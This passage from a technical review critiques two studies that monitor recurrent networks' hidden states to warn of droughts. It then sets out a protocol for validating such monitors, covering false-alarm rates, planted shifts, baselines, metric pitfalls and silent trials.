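In May, the Tamsui forecasts gave little evidence that the hidden state had gained useful information from training. The penalised network's root-mean-square error one hour ahead was 0.727, compared with 0.618 for forecasting the seasonal average. Although the study was about flood warning, no model correctly forecast any rain above 20 mm an hour. Foo and Chang point out that an ordinary GRU did no better, at 0.728, so the penalty had not made the forecasts worse. But this is weak evidence that the penalty is harmless, because both networks were already less accurate than the seasonal average.

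The networks did even worse on ERA5-Land, with an error of 1.164 against 0.668 for the seasonal average. Foo and Chang call that experiment a stress test, not a benchmark of accuracy. The networks did better on daily satellite rainfall, beating the seasonal average by about 10% in both Taiwan and the Horn of Africa.

Some of these figures do not appear to come from real weather. In the Tamsui basin, persistence, which repeats the latest value, had an error of 0.873 at both one and six hours. Real rainfall in the past hour predicts the next hour much better than the sixth. The error of persistence also had a standard deviation of 0.726 over the 1,000 replications. It should not have varied at all, because persistence involves no training and Foo and Chang say they kept the test set fixed for real data.

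The July paper offers a possible explanation, because in it Foo and Chang list the same forecasting benchmarks as simulations. In May they had presented them as results on observations and reanalysis, yet the ERA5-Land errors of 1.164 and 1.171 are exactly the same in both papers. It is unclear whether the May drought and flood tables also come from simulations, so for now they are weak evidence about real events.

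### Why the defect fell in July

Foo and Chang's two studies are inconsistent about how the defect signals a drought. Their May detector ignored falls in the defect, but in July they looked for a fall as the sign of a drought. If the July approach is right, the May detector could hardly have responded to droughts, yet it supposedly caught 84% to 88% of them.

The July direction makes sense for the real stations, where the networks received only rainfall, so every dry day supplied the same input. When a contracting network keeps receiving the same input, it settles towards a fixed point, so its steps shrink and the defect usually shrinks with them. A low defect in such a network may indicate little more than that it has rarely rained recently.

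The extra weather channels used in May do not explain the disagreement. The simulated droughts in July also included temperature, soil moisture and wind, and the defect still fell after a brief rise at the onset. The May detector could have responded only to that brief rise. The July paper does not cite the May one or discuss the reversal. It still warns, in line with the older view, that Turkey's long dry summers raise the defect in normal years.

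An operator who didn't know which way the defect would move could monitor both directions, but this would produce more false alarms. Filling gaps in the data could also cause false alarms. Foo and Chang keep stations with up to 25% of days missing, interpolate short gaps, and set the remaining missing days to 0 mm. A broken gauge would then look like a dry spell and push the defect in the direction that signals drought.

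### Forecast skill at real stations

For the July study, Foo and Chang trained a separate Elman network with 32 hidden units for each station, using 30 days of rainfall to forecast the next day. They compared it with a GRU and with the same network without the penalty. They used path length to measure how steady the hidden state was. The errors are mean squared errors on standardised rainfall, so always forecasting the average would give an error of roughly 1.

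| Region (stations) | Error with penalty | Error of GRU | Difference | Path length against unpenalised network | Path length against GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (39) | 0.816 | 0.814 | +0.2% | −49% | −31% |
| Germany (49) | 0.875 | 0.867 | +0.9% | −47% | −31% |
| Turkey (24) | 0.832 | 0.818 | +1.7% | −55% | −35% |
| Taiwan (21) | 0.777 | 0.769 | +1.0% | −43% | −21% |

Foo and Chang state that the penalised network matches the other two to within 0.5%, but its difference from the GRU is that small only in Texas. The differences elsewhere are still small, so the main claim, that the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly on this task, still holds.

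The penalised Elman network's gain in steadiness depends on which model it is compared with. The headline reduction of 43% to 55% is relative to an unpenalised Elman network, which had the least steady state of all the models. The reduction is 21% to 35% relative to a GRU and 8% relative to an LSTM, which was tested only in Taiwan. Someone who already runs an LSTM would therefore gain little steadiness by switching to a penalised Elman network. Adding the penalty to the LSTM might help more, but the study has no results for that combination.

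In Taiwan, a convolutional network with no recurrent state forecast about as well as the recurrent networks. Foo and Chang conclude that next-day forecasting does not require a carefully shaped recurrent state. This also means that training did little to make the state retain a record of a season's drought, unlike in a river model that has to track soil water.

### Four droughts

Foo and Chang then ran two CUSUMs for one drought in each region, one on the defect and one on three-month rainfall, both set to one false alarm a year. They repeated each run with ten random starting points for the network. A positive lead means the defect's alarm came first.

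| Drought | Defect alarmed | Rainfall index alarmed | Median lead, in days | Mean lead and standard deviation, in days | Runs with defect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2010–2015 | 96% | 92% | +140 | +136 ± 121 | 92% |
| Germany, 2018–2019 | 89% | 94% | +50 | +64 ± 287 | 74% |
| Turkey, 2013–2014 | 95% | 92% | +13 | −92 ± 315 | 54% |
| Taiwan, 2020–2021 | 83% | 77% | −17 | −49 ± 156 | 48% |

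Texas is the strongest result in either study. The median lead was positive at 34 of 39 stations, so the result does not depend on a few gauges or on one training run. However, the stations all recorded the same drought, so their agreement shows that the defect behaved consistently in that event but does not show that it would lead in the next one. In Turkey, the median lead was small and positive but the mean was negative, because the defect's late alarms were often very late.

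The SPI-3 baseline is also easier to beat than its name suggests. Foo and Chang used a 90-day running total with its seasonal cycle removed, and their Taiwanese drought data begin in 2012, so the record is well short of the 30 to 50 years that Keyantash (2014), in *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, recommends. They fed this total into a CUSUM instead of applying the −1 rule from May. Successive 90-day totals share 89 days, so they are strongly autocorrelated, which raises the threshold and delays the alarm. A method that warns earlier than this detector may therefore not warn earlier than the index that a drought agency reads.

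### Taiwan station by station

Taiwan's median lead is close to zero, but Foo and Chang argue that the lead varies with terrain. At five stations that they class as mountain water-supply catchments, the defect led by 72 to 127 days. On the wetter eastern and south-eastern coast, it lagged by a median of 200 days. They attribute the difference to steep slopes that store little water and dry out quickly.

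The station list only partly supports this grouping. Two of the five "mountain" stations, Taichung and Wuqi, are only 84 and 32 metres above sea level, while Chiayi, at 27 metres and with a lead of −281 days, went into the lowland group. Sorting by elevation alone gives a cleaner test. All four stations above 800 metres had positive leads, compared with four of the 13 lower stations where both detectors raised an alarm. The difference is suggestive, but four mountain stations in a single drought are weak evidence. The network also receives only rainfall, so how quickly a slope drains can't directly affect it.

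A more serious problem is that chance could explain the detection rates. The monitors ran from January 2020 to August 2021, about 609 days, with an average of 365 days between false alarms. If false alarm times are roughly exponential, a monitor has an 81% chance of going off in that period even without a drought. The defect went off in 83% of runs and the rainfall index at 77% of stations. On the eastern coast, where Foo and Chang describe the drought as weak or absent, the defect went off in 77% of runs and the index at every station.

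The leads have the same weakness, because a premature alarm counts as a longer lead. In the central catchments, most of the defect's alarms came in April and May 2020, before the rainfall deficit that Foo and Chang date from June. These may be early warnings, but each monitor already had a 34% chance of a false alarm by the end of May. Neighbouring stations also share weather, so one dry spring could have set off all five. In the May study, the alarm for a basin in the same part of Taiwan came on 12 July.

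In the south-western lowlands, the defect raised an alarm in 40% to 60% of runs, while the rainfall index never did. Chance alone should have produced more alarms than the defect raised at the stated ARL0, but Foo and Chang present the defect's alarms as a drought signal that the index missed.

### Simulated droughts with known starting dates

A real drought has no exact starting date, so Foo and Chang also simulated 250 droughts. From a known day in each simulation, the simulator made rain rarer and lighter and shifted temperature, soil moisture and wind towards drought conditions. All detectors had an ARL0 of 500 days.

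| Detector | Detected within 180 days | False-alarm ratio | Mean delay, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the defect | 92% | 0.20 | 65 |
| CUSUM on three-month rainfall | 83% | 0.11 | 119 |
| Threshold on the rainfall deficit | 10% | 0.00 | 124 |

Chance alone does not explain the alarms here, since a monitor with this ARL0 would go off in only about 30% of 180-day periods without a drought. The defect responded to the simulated droughts, and its CUSUM raised the first alarm in 89% of the runs where both CUSUMs raised one. However, its false-alarm ratio was nearly twice that of the rainfall CUSUM, whereas in May it had been about a third of the competing monitor's. Foo and Chang consider the earlier warning worth the higher false-alarm ratio when an early response is cheap and easy to reverse.

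The simulation does not show that the hidden state was necessary, because the network received soil moisture, temperature and wind, while the methods it was compared with received only rain. A CUSUM on soil moisture would have been an obvious comparison, as would one on daily rainfall without the 90-day total.

Foo and Chang did include a CUSUM on rainfall itself when they simulated the sudden onset of heavy rain. The CUSUM detected 95% of events after an average of three days, while the defect detected 14% after an average of 19 days. They conclude that the defect adds nothing when rainfall shows the change at once, and they explicitly claim no lead for flash floods. The simulation was daily, so it does not directly contradict the hourly Haikui result, but it leaves that result without any general support.

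### Does drought begin before the rain fails?

Foo and Chang suggest that the defect leads where a drought begins with a wider change in the weather before the rainfall deficit builds up, as in semi-arid Texas. They expect no lead where the deficit is itself the first sign, as in monsoonal Taiwan. This is a hypothesis from four cases, and they note that the droughts also differed in length, season and severity.

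The real-station data cannot support the hypothesis in that form, because the networks received only rainfall. A change in humidity, wind or soil moisture could not reach the hidden state until it affected the rain. The simulation does not test the hypothesis either, because all the simulated variables began to change on the same day. The defect still led by an average of 57 days, even though there was no advance signal to detect.

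The defect might still give some warning before the three-month index does. The daily pattern of rain may change before the three-month total has fallen very far, for instance if wet days become rarer and the dry spells between them longer, and the defect would respond to that within weeks. This could well happen in Texas, but it could be harder to detect in a strongly seasonal climate. However, the earlier warning would come from using a shorter memory than the index, and a count of wet days over the past month might provide it too.

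Foo and Chang's test on the Mei-yu, the early-summer rainy season in Taiwan, is consistent with this simpler explanation. They ran the detector on six seasons at 12 stations and compared it with a 15-day rainfall total. The defect's median lead was −2 days, and the lead was positive at only one station. They take this as evidence that the method works for slow droughts and not for rapid changes. But they also shortened the comparison index from 90 days to 15, so the test can't separate the effect of the season from the effect of a faster index.

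## How to validate a hidden-state monitor

A hidden-state monitor is worth running if it keeps to its stated false alarm rate on new data, detects both real shifts and ones planted in the data, raises alarms that are followed by worse forecasts, and does better than a simpler monitor would. The false alarm rate should be tested first because a monitor that goes off too often will pass several of the other tests by luck.

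### Does the false alarm rate hold on new data?

The operator runs the calibrated monitor on normal data that was not used for training or calibration and counts the alarms, resetting the monitor after each one. The count is usually small, so the estimate of ARL0 is imprecise. Suppose the target ARL0 is 500 days and the monitor raises seven false alarms in ten years. The estimate is 521 days, but if false alarms come at random times, the 95% interval for the expected count is 2.8 to 14.4, so the true ARL0 could be anywhere from about 250 to 1,300 days. If no alarm comes in T days, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the ARL0 is at least T/3, or one year if the test lasted three years.

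Two monitors with the same ARL0 on the calibration data may have different ARL0s on new data, so a fair comparison includes the number of false alarms each raised on the new data. If the counts differ much, it helps to repeat the comparison with thresholds that make the counts equal.

The supposedly normal data may also contain a shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared shift detectors on image datasets, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The detectors found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and upright. This difference was real but did not harm the classifier. An operator who finds a similar shift should exclude the affected period for every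 monitor being compared, including those that raised no alarm.

### Does the monitor detect planted shifts?

Real droughts rarely have an exact starting date, so planted shifts are the best way to measure detection delay. The operator takes unseen normal data, alters it from a chosen day onwards, runs it through the frozen forecaster and records when the alarm comes. Each kind of shift needs its own test. These examples suit a river model that reads only weather:

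| Kind of shift | How to plant it | What a useful state monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Raise every temperature by 2 °C | Raise an alarm |
| Variance | Multiply each temperature's departure from its seasonal normal by 1.5 | Raise an alarm |
| Dependence between channels | Keep the rain but take the temperatures from another year | Raise an alarm, although monitors of single channels should not |
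| Input–target relation | Keep the weather but cut the recorded flow by 30% | Stay at its false alarm rate |

The test of dependence needs a control because joining two years creates a small break on the starting day. Taking every channel from the other year creates a similar break but preserves the relationship between channels. The test of the input–target relation is itself a control because recorded flow doesn't enter this model's state. If the alarm rate rises in that test, information about the outcome is leaking into the monitor.

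Simulating a shift in rainfall takes more care than simulating one in temperature. Adding 1 mm to every day would leave no dry days, which almost any detector would catch. Removing some wet days at random is more realistic.

The size of the shift matters as much as its kind. Rabanser and colleagues introduced shifts of three strengths and varied the number of new images from 10 to 10,000. With 20 images, their best method detected 54% of the large shifts, 21% of the medium ones and none of the small ones. With 1,000 images, those rates rose to 96%, 66% and 40%. A detection rate therefore means little without the size of the shift. An operator could start with the smallest shift that raises forecast error by, say, 10%, then test a few smaller and larger ones.

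The droughts that Foo and Chang simulated in July are a good test of delay, but each one changed all the weather variables together, so the results don't show which kind of change the backward defect responded to.

The planted shifts should start on random dates that cover all seasons. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) warns that in some benchmarks the anomalies come at the end of each sequence, so a detector can improve its score just by flagging the last steps. A hidden-state monitor can do this by accident. A cell whose forget gate stays at 1 drifts further from its starting value over time, so it would look like a good detector if every planted shift came late. Running the same data without the shift would expose the problem, because the cell would still drift.

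### Does it detect real events?

Planted shifts cover only the changes someone thought of, so the monitor should also be tested on real events. The data should stay in chronological order, with the earliest years for training, the next for calibration and the last for the test. A random split would put some days of a drought in the training data and others in the test. The operator has to choose the score, the direction of the alarm and the seasonal adjustment before looking at the test years. The event dates should come from an independent source, such as a drought agency.

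The time allowed for detection also matters, because a monitor is more likely to go off by luck in a longer window. In Foo and Chang's test on the Taiwanese drought, a monitor had an 81% chance of doing so. With the same chance in each of four independent droughts, it would "detect" all four 43% of the time. With an ARL0 of 500 days and a limit of 90 days, it would detect all four by luck less than once in a thousand tries.

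Even without luck, four events establish very little. If a monitor detects each event with probability p, it detects four out of four with probability p⁴. The lower end of the usual exact 95% interval is the p at which that result would have a probability of 2.5%:

p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.40

A one-sided bound uses 5% instead and gives 0.47, and the Wilson interval, another common method, gives 0.51. So a monitor that detected all four droughts could still miss about half of future ones. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, the monitor would have to detect 29 independent events without a miss.

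The same limit applies to comparisons between monitors. If a hidden-state monitor and another monitor were equally likely to detect each drought first, the hidden-state monitor would still be first in at least three of four droughts 31% of the time, and in all four 6% of the time.

Training the network again from another random starting point does not add a drought. Suppose the monitor's lead over an index varies with a standard deviation of 80 days between droughts and 100 days between training runs. With E droughts and R runs for each, the standard error of the mean lead is

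√(80²/E + 100²/(E × R))

For four droughts, this is 64 days with one run, 43 with ten and 40 with a thousand. More runs reduce the noise from training but not the differences between droughts. Resampling the same droughts can't show what an unrecorded drought would look like either.

In their May study, Foo and Chang report that 1,000 replications brought the standard deviation of their detection rates and false-alarm ratios to 0.01 or less. They consider this precise enough to support a claim of a threefold reduction in false alarms. A detection rate of 88% over 1,000 independent droughts would have a standard error of about 0.01. For the Horn of Africa, they name two droughts, and only one falls within the test years.

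Extra stations help only if their weather differs. If the leads at 39 stations have an average correlation of 0.5 with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of two independent stations. In Foo and Chang's July study, the interval for the median lead across 17 Taiwanese stations runs from −200 to +72 days. That interval is already wide, even though it reflects only the variation between stations in one drought. Measuring the variation between droughts would require data on more droughts, from longer archives or distant regions.

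### Do forecasts get worse after an alarm?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a model under shift. Extrinsic evaluation measures the model's performance on shifted data with known outcomes, while intrinsic evaluation infers it from internal signs such as the distribution of the model's features. Hidden-state monitoring is intrinsic, so the operator needs extrinsic evidence that the monitor's alarms are related to forecast accuracy.

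A simple test compares the average forecast error in the 30 days after each alarm with the error on the same calendar days in other years. To see whether chance could explain a difference, the operator can move all the alarm dates by the same whole number of years and repeat the calculation. This preserves the season of each alarm and the spacing between alarms. Twenty years of data allow 19 such moves, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20.

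The choice of error measure can reverse the result. Little rain falls during a drought, so the absolute error of a rainfall forecast may fall even as the forecaster loses skill. Dividing the forecaster's error by the error of a seasonal-average forecast on the same days corrects for this.

When outcomes are scarce, the operator can choose which ones to collect. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then checked the original model on the images that the second classifier was most confident were new. In their experiments, they needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The check also revealed that one shift was harmless, because the new images showed familiar objects from unfamiliar angles and the model remained accurate. A hydrologist could send a team to measure the flow on days when the hidden state looks least familiar. These measurements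 would estimate the forecaster's error on those days, not its average error.

A monitor can fail this test and still be useful for another purpose. For example, a drought warning can be useful even when the rainfall forecast hasn't become less accurate, but it must come before a water shortage.

### Would a simpler monitor do as well?

To find out what the hidden state contributes, the operator applies the same alarm rule to five alternatives, with the same ARL0 and the same test events:

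| Alternative to monitor | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | The hidden state adds nothing useful to the data |
| Moving averages of the inputs | The state's only advantage is memory |
| Forecast errors | Waiting for outcomes costs nothing |
| States of an untrained network of the same shape | Training the network to forecast did not help |
| States of the same network without the special penalty | The penalty did not help |

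Each comparison can mislead if it is set up badly. If the hidden-state score combines channels, the input monitor should too, for example with a Mahalanobis distance. The moving averages should cover several lengths, such as 10, 30 and 90 days, fixed in advance. Forecast errors should enter the comparison on the day they would have become available. The untrained network should forget at about the same rate as the trained one, or the comparison will measure differences in memory rather than the effect of training. The unpenalised network needs its own backward projector, fitted after training.

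Neither of Foo and Chang's rainfall studies includes all five, but the July study ran the same alarm rule on raw rainfall for sudden heavy rain.

The untrained network can be hard to beat. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, proposed both it and the raw inputs as baselines. An LSTM with random weights had an F1 score of 0.789, slightly above a trained model's 0.775. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags). A larger random network may do better. In *Enhancing Time-Series Anomaly Detection by Integrating Spectral-Residual Bottom-Up Attention with Reservoir Computing* (2025), an ordinary random network had to be about twice as large to match an improved design on seasonal outliers.

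*Failing Loudly* was an early attempt to find which representation of the data detects shift best. Rabanser and colleagues compared raw pixels, principal components, random projections, trained and untrained autoencoders, and an image classifier's class probabilities. The table shows the share of deliberately introduced shifts detected with 1,000 new images, using either a separate test for each number in the representation or one joint test based on maximum mean discrepancy.

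| Representation | Separate tests | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's class probabilities | 70% | 50% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 56% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 55% | 59% |
| Raw pixels | 54% | 55% |

The classifier's outputs did best overall when tested separately, which supports the idea that training for a task produces a useful summary for detecting shift. But with the joint test they did worst of the four, and the untrained autoencoder did best, so the choice of test mattered as much as the choice of representation. A forecaster's closest equivalent to the classifier's outputs would be the forecasts themselves. Monitoring them needs no outcomes and would add a sixth baseline with little extra work.

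Later results on sequences are mixed. Features from a pretrained network beat raw images in Luo and colleagues' taxiing experiment, but an LSTM was the weakest of the three architectures that Gungor and colleagues tested. Rabanser and colleagues also left open how to handle correlated time steps, which are normal for a recurrent forecaster. Spacing out the readings and using a block bootstrap only partly solve this problem.

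### How the metrics mislead

ARL0 is an average over all normal days, so a monitor can have an acceptable ARL0 even if all its false alarms come in autumn. Counting false alarms by month will reveal this.

Average detection delay usually leaves out the events that a monitor missed. In Foo and Chang's simulated droughts, the average delay was 119 days for the CUSUM on three-month rainfall and 124 days for the simple rainfall threshold, but the CUSUM missed 17% of the droughts and the threshold missed 90%. Counting each missed drought as the full 180 days allowed raises the average to 130 days for the CUSUM and 174 days for the threshold. It also raises the average for the backward defect from 65 days to 74.

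The false-alarm ratio depends on how often events occur in the test data. If a monitor detects every drought and has an ARL0 of 500 days, about 42% of its alarms will be false when there is one drought a year, and about 88% when there is one a decade.

AUROC measures only how well a monitor's scores rank anomalous cases above normal ones, so it does not depend on how common anomalies are. This makes it easy to compare across datasets but a poor guide to how many alarms will be correct. Suppose normal and shifted scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that 1% of normal days exceed will catch 30% of shifted days. In an even mix of normal and shifted data, such as Gungor and colleagues used, 97% of the flagged days would be shifted. If only one day in 200 is shifted, 13% of the flagged days would be. AUROC also ignores detection delay, because it gives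 the first day of a drought the same weight as the hundredth.

Detection rates depend on what counts as a detection. Many studies of time-series anomalies use point adjustment, which credits a detector with an entire anomalous stretch if it flags any point within it. Suppose a 10,000-day record includes two 500-day droughts, and a detector flags 1% of days at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one day in each drought, so its F1 score is about 0.95 with adjustment, compared with 0.02 without. Kim and colleagues found the same effect on data from a water-treatment testbed. Random scores achieved an F1 of 0.969 with adjustment, higher than a published detector's 0.935, but only 0.216 without it.

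Counting a drought as detected whenever an alarm falls somewhere within it has the same weakness. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter version that counts only alarms in the first k steps of an event. Another remedy is to subtract what chance would achieve. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adjusts scores by the formula

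adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (maximum score − chance score)

The same formula works for detection rates. In Taiwan, the detection rate for the defect was 83% and the chance rate was 81%, which gives a score of 0.11. In the simulated droughts, the detection rate was 92% and the chance rate was 30%, which gives 0.89, so the simulation is much better evidence of detection.

Metrics without point adjustment are safer, but only if researchers report every attempt. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested these metrics with random scores that contained no information about the anomalies. On 250 series, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC 4% of the time, while the best of 41 attempts did so 60% of the time. When a series contains only one short anomaly, AUROC varies a lot by chance, so enough attempts will produce a high value. With the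 area under the precision–recall curve, the best of 41 attempts came within 10% of the best real detector only 8% of the time, because random scores keep this metric close to the share of anomalous points.

Among the random scores, random walks did best on AUROC. They drift smoothly, as hidden-state scores often do, so a random walk would be a useful extra check in the comparison. Anyone who tries six scores with three window lengths on five training runs has made 90 attempts and should report that number.

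### Benchmarks that are too easy

Public benchmarks offer more events than most operators have, but many are poor tests. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, identified four common faults: trivially easy problems, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies concentrated near the end of a series. In Yahoo's widely used collection, they solved 316 of 367 series with a single line of code, usually a rule that flags a sudden jump. They tuned the constants separately for each series, so these rules could not be used as detectors on new data. Even so, a recurrent network's success on a series this easy is not evidence that its hidden state is useful.

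Wu and Keogh, who assembled the archive that Lyu later used, recommend one anomaly per test series, so that a detector only has to find its location and the result is either right or wrong. This format doesn't measure the false alarm rate, which they say researchers should evaluate separately. Researchers have begun to change how they evaluate detectors. *PaAno* (2026), for example, drops point adjustment and uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark with corrected labels.

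One way to check a test of a hidden-state monitor is to run a one-line rule on the inputs for comparison. If the rule detects the planted shifts as quickly as the monitor does, the shifts are too obvious to show what the hidden state contributes.

### A silent trial

The last stage before relying on a monitor is to run it on live data without letting its alarms affect any decision. Existing warning procedures stay in force. A workable protocol would be:

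1. Record the versions of the forecaster and data pipeline, the score, the threshold, the time allowed for detection and the criteria for success. Change none of them during the trial.
2. Run the monitor and its baselines on data as they arrive, and keep a copy. Later corrections to the archive would make the monitor look better than it was.
3. Hide the alarms from the forecasters, so that they don't adjust their forecasts or look harder for a drought because of one.
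4. For each alarm from any monitor, choose a date without an alarm at the same site and season. Ask a reviewer who doesn't know which is which to look for sensor faults, pipeline changes and real environmental changes.
5. Plant shifts in a private copy of the live data at random dates, to check that the monitor still detects them.
6. When outcomes arrive, compare forecast errors after the alarms with those after the matched dates.

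With 50 sites and an ARL0 of 500 days, each monitor should raise about 37 false alarms in a year. That would be enough to estimate the ARL0 to within about a third if the sites were independent, but nearby sites share weather, so the real uncertainty will be larger. A year may well pass without a drought, in which case the evidence on detection still has to come from planted shifts and past events.

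The operator should put the monitor into service only if it meets the criteria set at the start, such as an acceptable false alarm count, larger relative forecast errors after alarms, and faster detection of planted shifts than the best baseline. If someone retrains the forecaster during the trial, the false alarm count restarts from zero.
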